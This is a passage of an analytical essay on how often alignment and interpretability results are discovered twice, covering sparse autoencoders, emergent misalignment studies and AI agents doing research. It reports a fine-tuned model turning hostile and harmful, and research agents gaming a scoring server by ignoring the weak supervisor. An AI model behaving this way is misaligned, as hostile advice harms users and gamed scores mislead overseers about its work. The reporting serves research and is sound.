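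Lee Sharkey, the lead author of the list of open problems, disagreed. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), he argued that the field had inherited nearly all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the study of the mind through networks of simple units. Neuroscientists already thought that a brain could spread one representation over many neurons. They also looked for the images that excite a neuron most, and damaged or cooled parts of a brain to find out what those parts did. The two fields had similar standards for a good result. In 2005 neuroscientists reported a human neuron that responded to the actress Jennifer Aniston, and in 2021 interpretability researchers reported an artificial neuron that responded to Donald Trump.

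Within this inherited paradigm Sharkey distinguished two "waves". From about 2012 to 2021, researchers earned credit by showing that artificial networks had any understandable structure at all. They then had trouble with neurons that respond to several unrelated things. The second wave began in 2022 with a study of *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Researchers soon adopted a way to separate the overlapping features, which neuroscientists had used since the 1990s. Sharkey thought that this second wave was in crisis by 2025, because nobody had a satisfactory definition of a feature and the method had mixed results on practical tasks. (His own team was developing a possible successor.)

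He conceded that the question was subjective, and that someone who saw the field as a branch of machine learning could validly call it pre-paradigmatic. A reader with a background in neuroscience thought some of the parallels were shallow. Almost every science increases or decreases something to see what happens, so a field that does this hasn't necessarily inherited a paradigm.

Sharkey's definition is close to Kuhn's broad sense of a paradigm, which is everything a community shares. Kuhn also used the word in a narrow sense, for an achievement that others extend. The 2022 study of superposition is a better candidate for that than the whole of neuroscience, because it gave researchers a specific puzzle and a fairly clear idea of what would count as solving it.

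The label matters little for duplication, because a bad paradigm can concentrate attention just as well as a good one. Tan and Sharkey could both be right if researchers share their methods and the methods are poor. Sharkey's history contains some evidence that researchers also share problems. Early versions of the second-wave method underestimated how strongly features were active, a fault known as shrinkage, and he cites four papers from 2024 that tried to fix it. Niehans described the same process in economics, where everyone who learns a theory can find its faults.

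A shared inheritance has not stopped researchers from rediscovering ideas from other disciplines. According to Sharkey, neuroscientists began observing neurons that respond to mixtures of things in about 1998, and researchers first identified such neurons in deep artificial networks in 2016. He thinks that knowing more neuroscience would have saved interpretability researchers some time, but not much. Another reader complained that they also ignored older research on explaining machine learning models, which had already discussed many of the same problems. As with the research on programs that read each other's code, these delays seem to have resulted from poor communication between fields.

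### Wentworth's postmortem

John Wentworth once expected alignment to acquire a paradigm and then progress much faster. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), he called that hope "basically dead". He accepted that some sort of paradigm had formed, but believed most researchers had converged on problems that were easy to make progress on. He compared them to the drunk in the old joke who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there.

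His main explanation is selection. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice tries to find a way to make a model report what it knows, even when someone could have tampered with the sensors that would reveal a lie. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for another field. Bob works on having AIs debate each other so that a person can judge their claims. He produces some small results, so he stays and funders keep funding him. The field can fill up with people like Bob even if nobody believes his problem is more important.

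Wentworth adds that researchers often notice the hard part of a problem, don't know how to start on it, and switch to something easier. He blames recruitment from student groups, whose members mostly lack the technical background to know where to start, and would prefer people with roughly the skills of someone with a physics PhD. He also suspects that AI companies favour whichever theory of safety is most compatible with building advanced AI quickly.

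In the postmortem, Wentworth assumes his central claim, that the popular problems are not the ones that matter for survival, and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. Selection for easy problems cannot establish this claim on its own because, as he says, the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones.

If his selection model is correct, duplication should be concentrated on tractable questions. Suppose that of 100 newcomers, half choose among 50 tractable questions and half among 350 hard ones, and that after a year 80% of the first group remain but only 10% of the second. That leaves 40 people on the tractable questions and five on the hard ones. Of the questions being worked on, about 35% of the tractable ones have more than one person, compared with less than 1% of the hard ones. Someone who can make progress on a hard question would be very difficult to replace, but most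 people who try will produce nothing, so the low rate of duplication doesn't help them.

People often agree that the field has a shared new direction, even when they disagree about its value. The highly critical *What just happened?* describes a "pragmatic alignment" paradigm at the three leading AI companies and blames it for helping them build more capable systems. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), the website for Arb's survey, has an entry for pragmatic interpretability, whose practitioners use simple tools on specific safety problems and no longer try to reverse-engineer a whole model.

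### Two Matryoshka autoencoders

The duplicate published a week apart concerns the main tool of Sharkey's second wave, the *sparse autoencoder*. A sparse autoencoder approximates the list of numbers representing a model's internal activity at one moment as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers call these entries latents and hope that each one corresponds to a concept. A typical autoencoder in this case used about 32 of its 36,864 latents at a time.

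Training rewards the autoencoder for using few latents, which causes a fault called *feature absorption*. Suppose one latent is active for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily", and another only for "Lily". The autoencoder should use both to represent "Lily", but it can use only one by storing the female part in the "Lily" latent and switching off the general latent for that name. The general latent then means "female words except Lily", which is harder to interpret and will mislead anyone who uses it to detect female words.

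In mid-December 2024 Noa Nabeshima (2024), in *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed a solution named after Russian nesting dolls. The latents have a fixed order, and training requires the first few to reconstruct the model's activity without help from the rest. If x is the original activity and x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, training minimises the total of the squared errors

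Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

over several values of m, together with any penalty for using too many latents. The "Lily" latent comes late in the order, so it is missing from the smaller sets. The general latent must respond to "Lily" there, or the error will be large.

About a week later, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) published the same idea under the same name in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*. They said they had worked "independently and in parallel". This is credible, because when Nabeshima's version appeared, Bussmann replied that he had been working on something very similar and would publish in a week, and he already had results from a larger model. The acknowledgments in the two posts list 18 people for help and advice, and nobody appears in both.

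| | Nabeshima | Bussmann, Leask and Nanda |
|---|---|---|
| Values of m | Ten for each batch of data, nine of them random | Five fixed sizes, from 2,304 to 36,864 |
| Tested on | An artificial example and a small model trained on children's stories | Gemma 2, with about 2 billion parameters |
| Order of latents | Rearranged during training | Left alone |
| Main result | No absorption on most runs of the artificial example, and less in the small model | Absorption of about 3%, against 29% for large ordinary autoencoders |

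This is a multiple discovery by almost any definition. The shared idea can be written as an equation, and the versions differ in the details. Without Nabeshima, other researchers would have had the idea about a week later.

Both teams also drew on the same recent papers. David Chanin and colleagues had described feature absorption and a test for it in September 2024. A 2022 paper by Aditya Kusupati and colleagues had used nested representations and the Matryoshka name for a different purpose. Anyone who knew both papers had the problem, a way to measure success and most of the solution. As with the golden rule in economics, the remaining step was short and many people could have taken it.

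Nabeshima's post ended by listing further work, including testing larger models and combining the method with a popular way of limiting the number of active latents. Bussmann had already done both. He suggested that they collaborate or at least "coordinate on not doing duplicate work". *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, March 2025) combined the two projects, and its two joint first authors tossed a coin to decide the order of their names.

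Because of the merger, a count of formal papers would show only one discoverer. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* excludes papers that cite each other, so its method could not have found the pair even if both teams had published separately at the same conference. Duplicates in empirical alignment work may be most visible in forum comments, which none of the databases cover.

### A surprise and two explanations of it

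In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues described an experiment in which they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, giving it extra training on a small set of examples. In these roughly 6,000 examples, it answered requests for code with insecure code and gave no warning. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to express hostility towards humans and give harmful advice in conversations unrelated to programming, which few researchers had expected. It did so in about a fifth of its answers to selected questions. The team called this *emergent misalignment*. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples explained that they needed insecure code for a security class.

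Before publishing, the team gave other researchers a list of possible results, without saying which were real, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real ones as very surprising. Asking beforehand gives better evidence than asking afterwards, when a result can seem obvious, and the ratings suggest that hardly anybody was looking for this effect.

A surprising discovery can still be one that someone else could easily have made. Emergent misalignment came out of a project on whether models can describe their own behaviour. The experiment needed only OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, and the team found a weaker version of the effect in an open-weight model. Many people were fine-tuning models on narrow tasks, and any of them could have found the effect by asking the model about something outside the task. The Leyden jar is a close parallel, as two experimenters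 came across it within months of each other.

A partial duplicate of emergent misalignment had appeared earlier in the same month, when Laurène Vaugrante and colleagues reported that models they had fine-tuned to deceive users about particular topics also produced more hate speech and stereotypes. Patinkin's rule would not count this as an anticipation, because their paper's central message was that an attacker could make models deceptive. Still, somebody would probably have described the rest of the phenomenon within a year or two if Betley's team had not.

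After the surprising discovery of emergent misalignment was published, researchers had a common problem to explain. Within two weeks of each other in June 2025, two teams traced it to *directions* inside models, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers can add to a model or remove from it.

Anna Soligo and colleagues made an open-weight Qwen model misaligned with a very small amount of retraining. They averaged its internal activity over misaligned answers and over acceptable ones, and used the difference between the averages as a direction in that activity. Removing this direction greatly reduced the misaligned behaviour, even in versions of the model misaligned by different training data.

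In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used sparse autoencoders to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They found several latents that became more active, including one they called a toxic persona. Strengthening that latent made the model misaligned, and weakening it reduced the misalignment. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored the model's normal behaviour.

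The team studying Qwen and the OpenAI team studying GPT-4o did not have time to copy each other. Whether they made the same discovery depends on how much detail the comparison includes, as it did for the pioneers of energy conservation. Both showed that a simple internal feature controls a broad change in behaviour. But nobody can directly compare a direction in Qwen with one in GPT-4o, and OpenAI also linked its feature to a kind of character, which a difference between averages cannot reveal.

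### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation prompting* is a way to train on flawed data without spreading the flaw to the model's general behaviour. If the training examples contain insecure code, for instance, the researcher adds to each one an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and leaves the instruction out when people use the model. One explanation is that the instruction already makes insecure code a likely response, so training does less to change how the model behaves without the instruction.

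Two papers introduced this method in October 2025 under the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan and colleagues (2025) tested it on several unwanted traits, including emergent misalignment. Nevan Wichers and colleagues focused on flawed training signals. For example, their prompts asked for code that passes the given tests but fails on other inputs, so that the model would not learn to write such code when nobody asked for it. Arb Research lists both papers in the same section as closely related work by Ariana Azarbal and colleagues.

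The method hides the unwanted behaviour more than it removes it. Tan and colleagues found that a model trained on insecure code with the inoculating instruction seemed normal by default, but telling it "You are evil" easily brought out emergent misalignment. The prompt "You write insecure code" also did so to some extent, and even a prompt about writing secure code had some effect.

It is harder to judge whether these papers were independent than it is for the Matryoshka autoencoders, whose shared name came from an older paper. "Inoculation prompting" had no such obvious source, so the two teams had probably been in touch before publication, though they may have developed the method separately and agreed only on the name. Both teams also had a strong hint from Betley's team, which had already shown that a harmless reason for writing insecure code prevented emergent misalignment. Inoculation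 prompting extends this change in the user's story into a deliberate training technique.

### Speed, access and the number of rivals

| Result | Teams | Time apart | Models required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka autoencoders | Nabeshima; Bussmann, Leask and Nanda | About a week | Open-weight |
| Directions behind emergent misalignment | Soligo and colleagues; Wang and colleagues | Under two weeks | Open-weight for one team, OpenAI's own for the other |
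| Inoculation prompting | Tan and colleagues; Wichers and colleagues | Under a month | Any that one can fine-tune |
| Emergent misalignment (in part) | Vaugrante and colleagues; Betley and colleagues | Under a month | Any that one can fine-tune |

These gaps are far shorter than most of the gaps between duplicates in conceptual work, which were as long as 20 years. In the first three cases, both teams were working on a problem that other researchers had described within the previous eight months. This fits the view that a shared problem causes multiples, but it fits crowding equally well, since a new and interesting problem attracts people whether or not they agree on anything else. The number of researchers and the use of shared methods grew together, so we cannot use these cases to separate the two explanations.

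These cases, like the historical ones, cannot show how common duplication is. To find out, someone could draw papers at random from Arb Research's list and ask each team whether anyone else had been working on the same result, published or not.

The answers might reveal many duplicates that fast publication now conceals. Suppose two teams start on a problem when it becomes public, and each is equally likely to finish at any time in the next 13 weeks. The chance that they finish within a week of each other is about 15%, so for every such pair, nearly six others would finish further apart. In those cases the slower team could read the faster team's post and drop the project, or present its own work as an extension. Some slower teams publish anyway and call the work concurrent, so the real ratio of hidden to visible duplicates is smaller. Even so, a few visible near-ties probably mean that a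 larger number of teams gave up.

Citation habits have the opposite effect. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda praised Nabeshima's work near the top of their post and compared the two methods in detail. Historians of energy conservation had to decide for themselves whether the discoverers' results matched, but here the discoverers have already done so. If conceptual researchers rarely make such comparisons, the record will exaggerate the difference in duplication between conceptual and empirical work.

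Limited access to models also reduces duplication. Outsiders can fine-tune GPT-4o but cannot examine its internal activity, so only OpenAI's staff could have found the toxic persona latent in it. Few people could duplicate such a result, even if many others use the same methods. This makes the company hard to replace, but not necessarily the employee, who may have a dozen colleagues with the same access and training. Outsiders can often establish the general point on an open-weight model, as Soligo's team did. If two companies found the same effect in their own unreleased models and kept it confidential, neither discovery would appear in a list of public work.

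### Wasted effort and independent confirmation

When a second team duplicates a result, the field loses whatever else that team could have done, but the second version is sometimes worth having. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda described their Matryoshka project and Nabeshima's as "a natural replication in both directions". Nabeshima had tested a very small model, so it was useful to learn that the method also worked on one many times larger.

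The differences between the versions were also informative. Nabeshima had rearranged the latents during training so that important ones came first, but the other team got good results without doing this. Nabeshima then rechecked the evidence for rearranging them and was no longer confident that it helped. A planned replication would probably have copied this step, whereas two teams that make arbitrary choices independently can show which of those choices matter.

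Much of the work was still redundant, since both teams had to build and tune the same basic method. Bussmann offered to coordinate after the first versions were finished. If the teams had known of each other in October, one could have built the method while the other prepared the tests, and they might have finished sooner. Their work would have lost some of its independence, but a third team could have checked the results independently later with little effort, because the code was public.

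Agreement between two teams confirms only what they tested separately. Both Matryoshka projects assumed that sparse autoencoders were worth improving and followed Chanin's account of what was wrong with them, so their agreement could not reveal a mistake in those assumptions. In March 2025, the same month as the joint paper, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders had done poorly on practical tasks and that it would give them lower priority. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the joint paper, led that team. Sharkey thought this report tipped the second wave into crisis.

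The method remained in use, and DeepMind referred to the Matryoshka work when it announced a new collection of autoencoders in December 2025. But anyone deciding whether to rely on sparse autoencoders at all would have benefited more from a second team testing them on practical tasks than from a second team fixing feature absorption.

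## Experiments in which AI systems do the research

The two teams that built Matryoshka autoencoders started with a known fault and a test that measured it. AI *agents*, models that can write code and run experiments with little supervision, now do a growing share of this kind of research. Such work should become easier to duplicate if anyone can give an agent a stated problem and a way to score the answers. This may be less true of work in which researchers must first find a question. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, but several experiments have measured how varied a model's ideas are or which tasks agents can finish.

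### How many different ideas a model has

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 4,000 research ideas on each of seven topics, including how to make language models more factual. The prompts included ten related papers and the titles of all the ideas the model had already produced, so that it could avoid repeating them. Even so, after Si and colleagues removed duplicates, about 5% of the ideas were left, or roughly 200 per topic.

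To find the duplicates, they used a small program that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The similarity of two lists a and b is

a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which equals 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction. Si and colleagues treated two ideas as duplicates if their similarity was above 0.8, a threshold they chose after reading pairs of ideas.

This measure may be too strict. All the ideas on a topic had the same subject and format, so they look similar even when they describe different projects. The study also has no human figure to compare with the 200, because its 49 experts wrote only one idea each.

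Still, a supply of 200 ideas would run out quickly if many people used it. Suppose that all 200 are equally likely and that two teams each ask the model for 50. Each team will get about 44 distinct ideas, about ten of which will also be on the other team's list.

The overlap grows if the teams also let a model choose the best idea. In the study, a model and one of the researchers separately selected 49 ideas each from the same pool. They had 17 ideas in common, whereas random selections would have shared about two. Two teams using the same model to choose would presumably have shared far more than 17.

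Expert reviewers nevertheless rated the model's ideas as more novel than the human experts' ideas. This is compatible with the repetition, since an idea can be new to the literature even if the model generates it for everyone who asks.

An idea's novelty on paper was also a poor guide to its results. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned human or AI idea. Other experts then reviewed the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. On many measures, the human ideas now scored higher. So even the 200 distinct ideas would probably have led to fewer than 200 distinct results worth having.

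### Nine copies of one model

In these studies, models from 2024 only proposed ideas. In April 2026, Anthropic described an experiment in which nine copies of a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, did all the research on one alignment problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave each copy its own workspace, a forum where it could read the others' findings, and a server that scored its methods.

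The problem was *weak-to-strong supervision*, or training a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. It stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A method's score is the share of the performance gap between the two models that it closes. If the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 80% after training on correct answers, a method that gets the strong model to 75% scores 0.75.

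In one version of the experiment, each copy received a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or giving some of the training data more weight. In another, the copies received no directions.

| Who did the research | Variety of methods | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, tuning four existing methods for seven days | Four methods, chosen in advance | 0.23 |
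| Nine copies without directions | Soon fell to a few kinds | Almost three times the human score |
| Nine copies with different vague directions | Stayed high | 0.97 |

Wen and colleagues measured variety by having Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of methods. They then calculated the *entropy* of the families in use at each moment,

−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of copies working on family i. If all nine copies use different families, the entropy is 3.2 bits. With six on one family and three on another, it is 0.9, and with all nine on one family it is zero. Without directions, the copies soon concentrated on a few families, particularly *self-training*, in which a model learns from its own answers.

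The result resembles Nakajima's example with sixteen boxes, where searchers who pool their clues tend to open the same box unless a coordinator assigns the boxes. The result is weaker evidence about separate teams, because the copies could read one another's findings and some may have followed a promising result instead of arriving at it independently. Two methods in the same family can also differ a great deal. And the directions may have helped partly because they were good hints, which would raise the score even if variety had no effect.

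More detailed instructions didn't help. When Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, many were again about self-training, and the copies made much less progress. Further rounds of sampling and debate reduced this concentration but didn't eliminate it. Many ideas that looked sound failed in practice, and copies that committed to them wasted time. These observations came from development runs, so they are less certain than the main comparison.

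The successful run took five days and cost about $18,000. The code and data are public, so another team could repeat the experiment for about the same price. Its agents might find a different method, which would not duplicate the original result but could replace it for somebody who only wanted a high score on this problem.

However, a method that scores well on this problem may not work well elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics tasks but only 0.47 on coding tasks, and it produced no significant improvement when researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's normal training system. The copies also found ways to cheat. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak model and told the strong one to choose that answer. Anthropic disqualified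 such entries, but this required people to detect the cheating.

Anthropic chose the problem because it has a single objective score, and acknowledged that most alignment problems are much less tidy. The experiment therefore shows that agents can do well on a specified problem, but it does not compare this with how well they do when they have to choose the problem.

### What agents finish without help

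OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives figures on a much wider range of work. It announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People still chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote, though this may partly reflect what researchers asked them to do.

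OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), in November. It estimated that in October agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, compared with 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better models may not account for all of the increase.

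Agents' success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Programmers can usually test whether such code works and how fast it is, so a clear measure of success evidently doesn't make a task easy. A researcher had already decided that all these tasks were worth doing, so the success rates don't measure how well agents would choose tasks.

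*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, gave models some of its own regular work, including planning research projects, and graded them by the standard it applies to employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested in November met that standard on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

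These faults would tend to increase duplication. A model that reuses existing ideas already repeats someone's work, and two copies of a model are probably most alike in their first attempts. But Hong did not count duplicates, and a small group's internal tasks may not represent research in general.

### Four thousand stated problems

Mathematics gives the clearest example of AI systems working on problems that someone has already stated and whose answers others can check. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026) that they contained solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

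The model therefore made progress on about 9% of the problems on its list, so a mathematician working on a randomly chosen one had about a 9% chance that OpenAI would publish a full or partial solution on a single day. The surveys of academic scientists suggested a risk of 2 to 3% over an entire project.

Few others could have done the same in October, because the model was private. But writing the prompt took very little work, and a company with an equally strong model could try the whole list at once. How much it would duplicate depends on whether the two models find the same problems easy. The second model would make progress on about 35 of OpenAI's 372 problems if the models' successes were unrelated, and on all 372 if they succeeded on exactly the same problems. Nobody seems to have published a comparison that would narrow this range.

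The need to check such results limits how quickly they become useful. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. However, many of the proofs came with formal versions that a computer can check. These let a team without specialist knowledge confirm that its agents have solved a problem, which makes it easier for outsiders to compete with specialists.

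People had already stated the 4,000 problems, often after years of work on the surrounding theory. The run did not test whether the model could find equally interesting problems.

### From stated problems to alignment

Alignment research has the same division. Shared benchmarks and open-weight models let everyone's agents try a method, see the score and improve it. An agent could, for example, try to improve a method's score on David Chanin's test for feature absorption. If agents like those of 2026 had been available, Matryoshka autoencoders might have had many more than two discoverers.

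Agents can also increase crowding without any new researchers. If agents let each of the 600 researchers in the earlier example pursue five of the 1,200 questions instead of one, the share of attempted questions that more than one researcher is working on would rise from 23% to 78%. Agents might also uncover new questions, which would lower that share. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's agents already did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, although several agents often work on the same project.

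Whether research is now easy to duplicate depends not only on whether it is empirical or conceptual. Logical induction is conceptual, but once Garrabrant and colleagues had chosen their criterion, whether any procedure could meet it was a stated mathematical problem. A strong model could try to solve it, and a computer could check the proof. Choosing the criterion was different, because many other definitions of good reasoning under uncertainty were possible and no score would have identified the right one.

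Similarly, proving that two FairBots cooperate is a short exercise for anybody who knows Löb's theorem. But it is harder to prompt an AI system to come up with the idea of having a program search for a proof about its opponent, unless the prompt already describes most of the solution.

Emergent misalignment was a surprise, and no benchmark had tested for it. An AI agent told to make a model write insecure code could have succeeded without asking the model about anything else, and so missed the finding. But an agent told to look for unexpected changes in behaviour might well have found it, since the experiment was simple. How easily AI can duplicate a result therefore depends on how much of the question somebody has already written down.

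This also changes what a person gains by finding a good question. Once the question is published, anybody with a strong model can try to answer it, so the person who asked may lose the credit for the answer within days. Researchers who want credit therefore have a reason to keep their questions secret, while those who want counterfactual impact have a reason to publish, because publishing a question gets it answered sooner, whoever answers it.

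Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations on which agents can improve their scores without exploiting design flaws. Such an evaluation might be hard to replace, but it would make a lot of later work easy to duplicate.

### Whether models will choose the questions too

Many people expect this remaining human advantage to disappear soon. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In interviews reported by The Rundown AI, its researchers criticised the agents' judgment and credited people with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights about training. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last.

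Other measures are also rising quickly. The best models averaged 65% on Epoch AI's tasks in October 2026, and about three weeks later Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading here means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

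Anthropic offers another reason to doubt that people will keep their advantage. Its agents may not need good taste in problems if they can cheaply try so many ideas that some succeed. This worked for weak-to-strong supervision, where a server could score every attempt. The argument is much less convincing for a question like "what is an agent?", because somebody would have to read thousands of proposed definitions and decide which were useful. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually be used to train agents to judge such work. If that succeeds, the argument would also apply to conceptual questions.

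People seem to be modestly better than AI systems at choosing research questions, but current evidence gives little reason to expect this advantage to last for many years. That evidence comes mostly from companies' reports on their own staff and from one group's tasks, and none of it measures how often two teams' agents choose the same question.

Even if models become good at choosing questions, their choices may be as repetitive as Claude's research ideas were. A coordinator can assign directions within one company, but nobody does this across organisations, so many researchers who ask the same model what to work on may get the same suggestion. Wentworth advised newcomers to bring in knowledge that other alignment researchers lack. Giving a model such knowledge might make its suggestions more varied, as the vague directions did for the nine copies, but nobody seems to have tried this with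 conceptual questions.
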